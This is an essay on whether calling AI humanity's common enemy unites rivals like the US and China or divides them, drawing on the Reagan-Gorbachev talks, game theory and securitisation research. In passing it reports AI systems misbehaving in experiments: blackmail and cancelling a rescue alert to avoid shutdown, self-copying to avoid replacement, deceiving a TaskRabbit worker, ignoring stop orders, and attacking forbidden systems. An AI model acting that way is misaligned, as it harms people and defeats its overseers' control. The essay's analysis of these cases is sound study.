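# Consequences of framing AI as humanity's common adversary

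## What it means to call AI a common adversary

In May 2026, shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Beijing, Thomas Friedman's New York Times column *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026) described artificial intelligence (AI) as a common enemy of the two countries. Friedman recalled the 1972 meeting of Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong, which led to a tacit alliance against the Soviet Union. In his argument, AI now takes the Soviet Union's place. He quotes Craig Mundie, a former head of research at Microsoft, who said of the new common problem, "It is not another country; it's a technology." Friedman argues that recent AI systems endanger both countries and that this danger gives them a reason to work together despite their rivalry.

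A common adversary frame describes AI as an opponent with its own aims that threatens all humans. Versions of it appear in newspaper columns, politicians' speeches and AI researchers' warnings. Some people who use it hope it will unite rival nations and groups. Critics reply that it divides people or makes AI itself more dangerous. People who agree entirely about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about these consequences.

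Friedman's adversary changes during the column. It is first "small, malign actors" such as terrorists and criminals who might get hold of AI, then the technology itself, and at one point a "new A.I. species we have conjured up". Cory Alpert makes a similar shift in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), where one sentence warns of AI systems "going rogue or being operated by bad actors". These are different threats, because people have lost control of a system that has gone rogue, while bad actors still control the systems they operate.

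### Four descriptions of the threat

In its full sense, the common adversary frame treats an AI system as an agent that pursues goals and may act against people to reach them. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, gave a clear version at a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill in April 2026. In the transcript, which appears in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Krueger compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to "summoning an alien species". The reasoning is that companies are designing AI agents that can act for long periods without supervision, but nobody knows how to reliably give such a system the intended goals. A system with some other goal would resist being switched off, because once off it could no longer pursue that goal.

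Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the same panel about an experiment in which a model learned that it would be shut down at 5 p.m. The model went through the email system, found that the chief executive responsible was having an affair, and threatened to tell the executive's wife and colleagues. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, prefers to compare AI to a tiger cub, which is harmless while small. All of them see the machine as the opponent, and their remedy is to learn how to control its goals or not to build it.

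The hazard frame describes AI as a danger without goals or hostile intent, like a pathogen or a reactor meltdown. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, criticized the whole debate after the Washington summit of September 2026 for using the wrong model, the hotline that Washington and Moscow installed after the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states, sit in known places and are controlled through chains of command, but AI spreads differently. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang would prefer an early-warning system to an open line between two senior officials. Under this frame, the task is to detect the danger early and contain it, since there is nobody to deter or bargain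 with.

Most of Friedman's column is about AI as a weapon used by human opponents. Friedman imagines two men in a cave who, with a laptop, a satellite terminal and the latest models, could attack any society's critical infrastructure. Mundie adds that China and the United States have each known for years that if one took out the other's electricity grid, the other could reply in kind. The threat of retaliation does little to deter a gang with no grid of its own. Mundie proposes that the two countries take the lead in controlling who gets the most capable systems and in building defences against them.

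In the rival-state frame, AI is a prize and the opponent is another country. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Trump's remark to reporters in July: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, quotes a stronger remark from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in September: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." The remedy in this frame is to build faster and keep the other side behind. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) disputes that there is a single finish line and a single victor, arguing that the United States and China are following different paths. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University told Sanders's panel that the story of a US-China race was inaccurate. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, worried that a preoccupation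 with rivalry would lead both countries to miss one of the few areas where they could still cooperate.

One event can fit all four descriptions. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, as Alpert recounts in The Straits Times, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Someone who thinks of AI as an agent will ask what the model was trying to do. An engineer who thinks in terms of hazards will ask how it got out, and a police officer will ask who gave the instructions. A strategist in Beijing might mainly notice that the model was American.

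The remedies can also conflict. Telling a foreign government early about a dangerous model makes sense if the model is a shared hazard, but looks reckless if the two countries are in a race. Keeping a model from the public hampers criminals, but does nothing about a model that misbehaves inside its own developer's network. Governments may therefore agree that AI is dangerous and still have different opponents in mind. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks in September 2026. It does not mention human extinction, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026). Chen's main concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability, followed by cyber threats to sensitive and personal information.

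### What a frame is

Each of the four descriptions is a frame. In the definition researchers cite most often, the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient". This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect*, a study of metaphors in Mandarin, quotes Entman and uses COVID-19 as an example. Talk of a war on the virus emphasizes its danger and the urgency of acting, but leaves out the search for its source, the recovery afterwards and the need for social distancing.

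Frames can alter what people expect even when nobody takes them literally. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* cites a study in which people who read about a flood or hurricane as an antagonist tended to forecast more damage than those who read a literal description or one that compared it to a vehicle. Presumably none of them believed that floods or hurricanes have hostile intentions. In another study from the same review, people were more likely to intend to get a flu vaccination after reading about influenza as a wild animal, a weed or an invading army.

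However, the effect is not reliable. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* describes an experiment in which participants read about the pandemic in either neutral or military language, then chose between courses of action, to test whether the military language led them to favour more military options. *Exploring pandemic metaphors in educational contexts* reports that the war frame alone had no direct influence in this experiment on whether people accepted warlike claims, and that their social and political characteristics and sources of information mattered more. Calling AI an enemy therefore does not necessarily change people's minds in either direction.

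Whether AI is humanity's adversary is a separate question from what happens when people call it one. Even if superintelligent AI really would turn on its makers, warlike language about it might lead governments to hide their research from one another. Talk of a common enemy might also bring two governments to the negotiating table even if AI systems never have real aims. Evidence that AI is dangerous therefore does not show that calling it an enemy helps, nor do the bad effects of doing so show that the danger is imaginary. Accuracy still affects how useful the frame is over time, because people who misidentify their opponent will tend to choose the wrong remedy.

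### Terms from psychology and machine learning

The hope that a shared enemy unites people draws on older research on relations between groups. A superordinate goal is one that two groups both want and neither can reach alone. Muzafer Sherif was among the first psychologists to study such goals, in an experiment at a boys' summer camp. *Promoting prosocial behavior in an unequal world*, which reviews this work, adds that if one group has far more resources than the other, their members may see each other as too different to act together.

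A superordinate threat endangers two or more groups and makes the differences between them matter less. *Prosociality during COVID‐19* cites research on a flooded community, where a sense of common fate was associated with stronger community identification and more social support.

Common ingroup identity is the sense that members of formerly separate groups belong to one larger group. People tend to favour their own group, and in theory a wider "we" redirects this favouritism towards people who used to be "them". The widest possible "we" is humanity. *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* asks whether humanity can be an ingroup at all, and whether some versions of that identity improve relations between groups more than others. According to *Self-transcendent emotions and global identity in the context of a global threat*, shared threats such as climate change or a pandemic can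 activate a sense of belonging to humanity, but the strength of that sense varies with circumstances.

None of these ideas requires an enemy, since even a flood, which has no intentions, can bring neighbours together. Framing AI as a hazard could in principle have the same effect as framing it as a common adversary, so anyone who prefers the language of enemies needs a further reason. One possible reason is that humanity has no rival group to define itself against, and an AI with its own aims would become one. Experiments could test whether people respond more strongly to that kind of opponent than to a hazard.

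Misalignment, a term from machine learning, means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. Krueger gave the Sanders panel a modest example, in which a researcher at Meta asked an AI system to clean up an email inbox. The system started deleting all the emails and continued despite repeated orders to stop. Misalignment covers such failures as well as deliberate plots, so a misaligned system need not be hostile.

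Language models, the programs behind chatbots and most current AI agents, acquire their behaviour in two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and in doing so picks up facts, styles and habits of association. In post-training, the developer trains it further to shape its behaviour, for instance so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that the pretraining text contains a great deal of discussion of AI systems.

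### How AI differs from earlier shared threats

Unlike a flood, AI has people who build it, companies that own it and investors who fund it. Senator Sanders told the panel that four companies expected to spend almost $700 billion on data centres in 2026, which by his reckoning equalled one Manhattan Project every three weeks. Describing AI itself as the opponent can leave out these investors and engineers, or count them among the threatened. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) brings them back into the account by identifying the threat as accelerationism, the belief that AI development should go as fast as possible. Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, sits on the board of a political committee that campaigns for AI safeguards.

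States also stand to gain from AI. According to *The Myth of the AI Race*, the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan promised overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages to whichever country dominates the technology. A government that fears AI may still want more of it, particularly if it fears a rival's AI more than its own.

Both of these features have precedents. States built nuclear weapons and gained power from them, and companies and governments profit from the fossil fuels that warm the climate. But a warmer climate is a by-product that hardly any government sought, whereas buyers want most of the AI abilities that cause alarm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

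AI systems learn from what people write, including what they write about AI, and this has no real precedent among common adversaries. A virus, for example, does not change according to how newspapers describe it. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told Sanders's panel that AI is "a mirror". Zeng's institute had sorted the safety threats from AI into 94 classes and found a counterpart for each in human society, which Zeng took as a sign that AI had learned them from human data. If that is right, descriptions of AI as an enemy could become part of the data developers use to train the next system. Using the frame might then help to make it true, which would make its accuracy harder to separate from its effects.

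### Three views of the consequences

Supporters of the common adversary frame hold that a shared danger from AI can give rival nations and groups a reason to cooperate. Opponents answer that naming AI as the enemy sets people against one another and draws attention away from the companies, governments and criminals whose conduct could be changed by policy. Others argue that hostility towards AI could help make AI hostile, through the text models learn from and the relationships people form with AI systems.

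## The view that a shared threat from AI can unite rivals

Geoffrey Hinton thought countries would work together to prevent a takeover by AI systems smarter than people "because all of the countries don't want that to happen", according to *Geoffrey Hinton*, Alicia Shapiro's AiNews report on a seminar at the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences. He thought China's leaders, for example, would want humans to stay in control of AI so that they could keep their own power. He expected countries to refuse to cooperate on some of AI's other grave dangers, such as autonomous lethal weapons, because all the major arms suppliers are making them.

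This argument requires very little goodwill between rivals. Two governments can spy on each other and arm against each other, and still both prefer that governments remain in charge. In a conversation broadcast by GZERO Media (2025), Hinton proposed that instead of trying to dominate AI, people should give it something like "maternal instincts" so that it would care about them. A country that discovered how to do this would presumably lose little by telling its rivals, because their AI would then also be less likely to take over. So Hinton sees a takeover as a shared threat, but does not want people to treat AI as an enemy to subdue.

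Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, and they want governments to ban it. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they urge campaigners not to demand agreement on AI art, drone warfare or AI in schools. People who disagree about all of these can still object to human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't ask rival countries to reconcile first. During the Cold War, they write, East and West saw each other as terrible threats, but saw nuclear war as a threat "different in kind" and cooperated to avoid it.

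### AI itself, or the people who use it

Hinton, Yudkowsky and Soares see the threat as AI that nobody controls. Other supporters of the view also count people who misuse AI as part of the threat. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, cites scientists' warnings that humans may lose control of autonomous AI systems, and adds that AI in the wrong hands could make biological or chemical weapons easier to obtain. Greminger hopes that a "shared instinct for self-preservation" will bring rivals together, since no responsible country wants to cause a catastrophe. However, the article's only example of the United States and China moving closer mainly concerns misuse by people. The two countries seem to be exploring ways to keep the most powerful models away from malign actors.

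Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025), feared both AI itself and the people who would misuse it. To show that AI might turn on people, the column quotes a Bloomberg report of an experiment with leading models. Researchers told the models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that the executive lay unconscious in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. The models could cancel the rescue alert, and more than half did. But when Friedman describes who will destabilise the two countries, he lists thieves, scam artists, hackers, drug dealers and terrorists.

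The same column also makes an argument about trade that does not depend on an attack. If every product contains AI and neither America nor China trusts the other's AI, trade between them may shrink to American soybeans and Chinese soy sauce. Friedman imagines a Chinese artificial hip that constantly collects data about the patient and adjusts itself. He would refuse it unless the two countries had agreed on common ethical rules for such devices. Safe trade in AI products is therefore a superordinate goal for them.

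By May 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards misuse. In the Oman Observer's version of his column, *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), Friedman calls the new shared threat "a metastasising disorder" and describes AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks as the most urgent part of it. He lists AI alongside climate change, pandemics, migration, fragile supply chains and the spread of nuclear and biological weapons as problems too big for any one state. "Foe" is an odd word for these problems because most of them have no leader or plan.

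Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, had made a case for working with rivals that did not depend on a common enemy. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he expected the American national security establishment to lose control of some of what it created. Other countries, often with lower safety standards, would have accidents too. Military superiority offers little protection against such accidents, because deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". If a rival accidentally released a pathogen, a computer virus or an AI system, it could affect the United States as well. Danzig therefore wanted the United States to help its opponents control their own technology, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties.

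Hinton's argument works better for an AI takeover than for misuse in one respect, which is that states have a stronger common interest in preventing a takeover. No government gains if AI takes power away from all of them, but a government may well gain when criminals or militants attack its rival, and some governments shelter hackers for that reason. But states find misuse much easier to believe in, since they have all dealt with cyberattacks and have never seen an AI takeover.

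### Reagan's alien invasion

The argument so far is that everyone would lose, so each state has a selfish reason to help prevent the loss. A second argument, based on identity, is that people facing a non-human opponent would feel human first and American or Chinese second. Its best-known advocate is Ronald Reagan, who made it about aliens.

On 19 November 1985, during their first summit, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev dined at the Soviet mission in Geneva. The U.S. State Department's memorandum (1985) of the toasts records that Reagan had just been talking to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, about Halley's Comet. Reagan said that if people found out that aliens were approaching on the comet to attack the Earth, this would unite all the peoples of the world. He then quoted the Bible to the effect that "we are all of one blood".

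Two weeks later Reagan told the story at a high school in Maryland, this time as something he had said to Gorbachev in private. According to the Reagan Foundation's *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School* (1985), he imagined the two countries forgetting "all the little local differences" and discovering that "we really are all human beings here on this Earth together". Gorbachev later remembered a more practical conversation, quoted by We Are The Mighty, a military entertainment site. In his account, Reagan suddenly asked by the fireside whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States, and Gorbachev answered, "No doubt about it."

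The official records of that day's private talks contain neither version. The State Department's memorandum of the afternoon talk, which did take place in front of a fireplace, covers a long argument about space weapons. On the walk there, the two leaders discussed Reagan's old films. The memorandum of the morning talk does not mention aliens either. Neither document is a full transcript, so the private exchange may still have happened, but only the dinner remark has a record from the time.

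On 21 September 1987, Reagan told the United Nations General Assembly "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" if the world faced an alien threat (Reagan Library, 1987). People who quote the speech often leave out what came next. Reagan asked whether an alien force was already among us, and identified it as "war and the threat of war", a danger that people create themselves. He returned to the subject in Chicago in 1988 when asked about the most important need in international relations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens*.

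These remarks are a thought experiment, so they show only what Reagan expected people to feel. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, a review of why people are sometimes drawn to outsiders, offers some support from anthropology. It quotes Reagan and suggests that a threat requiring several groups to defend themselves together can make "yesterday's enemies into today's allies". Several anthropologists have described tribes as alliances of smaller bands that joined to compete with other groups. On Choiseul, in the Solomon Islands, groups often formed alliances to fight similar coalitions.

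However, the enemies in these cases were other people, and allies need not feel much attachment to each other. In one kind of Yanomamö alliance the review describes, two groups invite a third to a feast and then attack the guests. Groups like these may have cooperated because they benefited from it. Researchers have begun to test in experiments whether an AI opponent makes people identify more with humanity.

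### The race in numbers

Hinton's argument does not settle whether a shared threat can unite rivals, because each state controls only its own behaviour. A country that does not want an AI takeover should not risk one, but two states that both dread a disaster can still race towards it. A small game with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain themselves or race to build superintelligence. Each gets 3 if both restrain and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If we ignore the shared danger, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other restrains and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly how people who speak of a race with China see the situation.

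Racing could also lead to a loss of control, which would hurt both states equally. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 15 percent chance of losing 10 counts as 1.5. In this example, each state's expected loss is 1.5 if one of them races and 2 if both do.

| What the states do | Payoff without the danger | Expected loss to each | Payoff with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
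| Both restrain | 3 each | 0 | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 1.5 | 2.5 for the racer, −0.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 | 0 each |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because a state that expects the other to restrain itself gets 3 by doing the same and only 2.5 by racing. Mutual racing is also stable. A state that expects the other to race gets 0 by racing too and −0.5 by holding back, because it would fall behind and still bear most of the danger. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

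A worse danger from AI makes cooperation easier, but fear of it is not enough, because each state still needs some trust that the other will hold back. Suppose one racer is enough to cause an expected loss of 10 for both states, and a second racer adds nothing to that loss. A state would then choose restraint if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that the other would do the same. If it were certain that the other was racing, it would race too, because that would give it −8 instead of −9.

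The two states may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one state is so confident in its engineers that it puts the chance of disaster from its racing alone at 5 percent instead of 15, which makes its expected loss 0.5. It now expects 3.5 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races. The other state still believes in the full danger, but once it sees its rival racing, it races too, since 0 is better than −0.5. Both states end up with 0 instead of 3 because one of them was optimistic about the danger.

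*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, gives a reason to doubt such optimism. States want superintelligence partly because it might overwhelm any army in the world, but a system that powerful would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. The possible loss therefore grows with the possible gain. Racing also makes loss of control more likely, because states under pressure move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. But the paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is, and in the game, a change in that probability was enough to make a state race.

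It is unclear how widely governments share the belief that the argument depends on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes humanity losing control as the less familiar risk of a race, which policymakers need to recognise. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by Greminger's own centre, the GCSP, was more optimistic. It reported in July that the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks. Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argued that the United States and China had a strong common interest in preventing harm from misaligned AI and malicious actors. The 2026 summits tested such claims. Agreement may also be harder to act on when nobody knows how far AI can advance before the danger begins, a difficulty familiar from climate change.

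The argument from interest thus requires both states to believe in the danger and to have grounds, through either trust or verification, to expect restraint from each other. It does not require an enemy with intentions, since an expected loss of 1.5 from an accident would give the same results as one from a scheming machine. A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs argued along these lines that countries rushing to deploy unsafe AI endanger themselves as much as their opponents, with "no need to fear a robot uprising". Calling AI an enemy could still help if it convinced more people that the danger was real, or if Reagan was right and it made rivals trust each other more. The game cannot settle either claim, because both are about psychology.

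### What the Cold War agreements show

Most supporters of this view appeal to the Cold War. Russia Matters' *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* cites US-Soviet nuclear arms control as a precedent for Hinton's "one hope", that the United States and China will see that "we're all in the same boat". Yudkowsky and Soares cite the direct line between Washington and Moscow and the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Greminger adds cooperation on infectious disease and the ozone layer, and two recent agreements reached in a more fragmented period, the UN Convention against Cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation.

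These are good precedents for the argument from interest but poor ones for the common adversary frame, because the Americans and Soviets feared war with each other and had no third party to unite against. Friedman's comparison with Nixon and Mao in 1972 is different, since the United States and China did have a common enemy in the Soviet Union. It shows that rivals can unite against a hostile state. But a hostile state has a government that can negotiate, and everyone can tell who belongs to it. Neither is true of "disorder" or of an AI system that does not yet exist.

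The strongest agreement from Reagan's presidency was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which he and Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It eliminated the two countries' intermediate-range missiles (Belfer Center, 2007). Reagan had announced an agreement in principle in the same UN speech in which he mentioned aliens. But the record of the Geneva talks two years earlier suggests that the leaders already shared a fear of nuclear war and that something else was blocking an agreement.

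By the fireplace, Reagan offered to share the results of the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to develop missile defences. Gorbachev asked why Moscow should believe that promise when Washington did not believe Moscow's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He also warned that the Soviet Union would respond to the programme in any way it could, including by building more offensive weapons. This is a security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other and prompt it to respond in kind.

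Gorbachev also told Reagan he would open Soviet laboratories to American experts if the purpose was to verify a ban on space weapons. Reagan wanted to keep his missile defence programme and did not accept the ban, so they left the matter unresolved. In the terms of the game, both leaders preferred mutual restraint to a race, but each needed a way to be sure the other would hold back, and they disagreed about which weapons counted as part of a race.

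Earlier that day, Reagan had told Gorbachev that countries arm themselves because they distrust each other, not the other way around. The article from Russia Matters takes a similar position on AI. It argues that effective regulation would require detailed, intrusive monitoring and frequent rule changes, which are much harder to arrange in the atmosphere of a cold war. On this account, the United States and China would have to improve their relations before they could act together on AI, whereas Friedman and Greminger hope that the danger itself will bring them together. Greminger claims only that a shared sense of threat may bring rivals "to the table", and supports a light agreement on definitions of extreme risk, minimum safeguards and collective responses instead of heavy regulation.

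Even a light agreement needs some way to check compliance, which is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because private companies around the world develop AI. Friedman describes Craig Mundie's proposal for a "trust adjudicator", a kind of referee inside every AI system that would check each action against a country's laws, or against widely shared moral principles where no law applied. Working groups on technology, law and diplomacy, modelled on US-Soviet arms control, would negotiate the details, and the two governments would then have to trust the adjudicator. Friedman concedes that the plan may be impossible, partly because AI systems may already be too clever for such controls.

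## The view that naming AI as the enemy divides people and misdirects policy

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass humanity and threaten its survival. According to Dong Ting's essay *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), which first appeared in China Daily, scientists and officials from China, the United States and Europe nodded gravely. But Dong writes that countries go back to competing as soon as the panels at such conferences end. This raises the question of why a threat to everyone's survival would not unite them.

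Dong argues that countries compete to define the danger. The blast and radiation of a nuclear weapon can be measured, and climate scientists have agreed indicators. But nobody can yet prove whether the worst danger from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination by algorithms or a takeover by superintelligence, so each party can promote the danger that suits it. American talk of existential risk from "frontier models", the most advanced systems, makes American companies look like both the source of the danger and essential to controlling it. Europeans stress ethics and trustworthy AI, which lets them build on their expertise in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, and so argues that a few nations should not monopolise its governance. Companies compete too, by choosing safety tests that favour their own methods.

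If Dong is right, a call to unite against AI will not sound neutral to the people it is meant to unite. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Smith (2026) wanted to make China "properly scared". A Chinese official who read that might wonder what Americans stood to gain from the fear. Thorbecke noted the same week that Beijing was already dismissing Silicon Valley's warnings as fearmongering.

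Dong replies in part that a risk may be real even if people construct their accounts of it to suit themselves, and so still wants technical research, contingency plans and international cooperation. Dong would have countries try different forms of governance and learn from each other rather than adopt one global framework.

The diagnosis is also incomplete. Two states that agree about a danger can still race, as in the assurance game, so a settled definition of AI risk would not end the competition. States also do not need a complete definition to cooperate. Washington and Beijing can rank the dangers differently and still both want to stop criminals from using AI to attack power grids.

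### Exceptional measures

American officials have given at least two accounts of AI risk, though Dong treats the United States as if it had one. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how Americans turn AI into a security issue. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures. The theory is about whether an audience accepts that the threat is real, which it may or may not be.

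The two researchers collected 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "regulation", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted the codes and checked which appeared together. They distinguished two main kinds of language. Threat language names an antagonist, urges haste and justifies measures such as secrecy. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm, and supports precautions, monitoring and regulation.

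President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used risk language. Regulation made up 20 percent of the codes assigned to its text, and militarisation less than 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation made up 3 percent and militarisation almost 11 percent. That report mentions China 696 times. Most of the scientific and technical organisations wrote about protecting humanity rather than the nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class one of these organisations' texts, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, as threat language. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

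Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells then discuss what such language could be used to justify. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Governments might also restrict exports or, at the extreme, use mass surveillance to catch anyone developing a destructive technology. A state that saw its rival close to a decisive system might even bomb the rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells repeat a warning from Ole Wæver, who helped develop securitisation theory, that states may use securitisation to expand their power without justification.

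This is weaker evidence against the common adversary frame than it first appears. The antagonist in the most militarised government texts was China, so the Manhattan Project proposal is evidence of the dangers of the rival-state frame. The Center for AI Safety's statement names no opponent and compares AI to pandemics. The study also counted words in selected texts and did not test whether those words led to any policy. Mass surveillance fits a common AI enemy better than the other examples do, because a government would have an excuse to watch everyone with computers if anyone with enough of them could build the enemy.

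People who think the danger is extreme can reply that exceptional measures may be necessary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that governments can use normal politics to require developers to report their training and test results, as they already do with drug companies and aircraft makers. But they think a government would probably have to securitise AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. People who want that much control will therefore find the alarm useful.

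Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue, more hopefully, that a country acting out of fear for itself can protect others by accident. States gave up their biological weapons programmes for reasons of national security, and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Similarly, if the United States forces its companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, the models will also be harder for terrorists to steal. States are more likely to take precautions that help everyone if they fear AI-designed pathogens more than they fear losing the race.

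### The people who build and sell it

Critics say that talk of an AI enemy lets the companies that own AI escape blame. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that warnings about superintelligence turn questions about companies, workers and surveillance into abstract puzzles about machine minds. For example, an Amazon warehouse worker whose handheld device calculates the route to each item and monitors bathroom breaks has a complaint against an employer, which existing political methods could deal with. O'Sullivan thinks that governments neglect such complaints while they set up task forces on hypothetical future systems. He says the warnings also cast the builders of AI as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that calls for huge investment and little regulation.

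Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found a similar gap in academic work. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many of the papers treated AI as a competitor to humans, a habit the reviewers trace to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person. Few discussed politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. However, because the reviewers selected papers whose main subject was existential risk, we cannot tell from their results whether those papers drew attention away from work on companies or left that work to other people.

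Some people who warn of extinction have also targeted AI companies directly. The Center for AI Safety helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing and made large AI companies legally liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Hyams worries as much about jobs, children, disinformation and inequality as about existential risk, and blames the same rush to build AI for all of them. People can evidently fear AI and also be angry at its makers, but someone who hears only that AI is the enemy does not learn whom to hold responsible.

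A more cynical version of this objection is that frightening stories about AI help sell it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told American television audiences that when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, could not solve a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, it hired a person through TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, and claimed to have a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* reports from the transcripts that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, and nudged it when it lost track of the job. OpenAI's published account left out these prompts. The essay suggests a commercial motive, since the cunning that frightens people also makes a machine impressive enough to buy.

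The essay makes the same complaint about Hinton, who told a London audience about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. In the transcripts Quanta examined, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs. Hinton answered that he had relied on a different document, published by the AI company Anthropic, and that any sufficiently intelligent agent would adopt survival as a subgoal. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was not convinced, and said that a person asked to fetch coffee does not start by gathering all the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them.

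The Quanta essay, which appeared by April 2026, concluded that there was no reason to fear AI tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown unless people told it to. That conclusion soon became harder to believe. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems they had been told to leave alone. Nobody had scripted the attack, though it does not prove that the agents wanted to survive.

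Some of the warnings are also hard to dismiss as marketing. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In posts that Smith reproduces, Coxon wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", and added that many executives played down their fears in the press. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. A researcher who resigns in protest is unlikely to be trying to increase the company's sales. But sincerity answers only part of the objection, because a sincere warning that a product is extremely powerful may still attract investors.

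### How the label moves to people

People who believe that AI threatens humanity may start to see those who build it, fund it or speak well of it as traitors. Supporters of AI can also treat its critics as enemies. Hyams quotes a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who listed calls for safety, ethics and responsibility among the "enemies" of civilisation and described slowing AI down as "a form of murder". Hyams thinks that supporters of rapid development later found this argument unpopular and began arguing that America must race or lose to China. Hyams calls the new argument "a self-serving con", because many of the people making it have money in AI. Hyams's own opponent, accelerationism, also has human supporters, so opposing it may divide people too.

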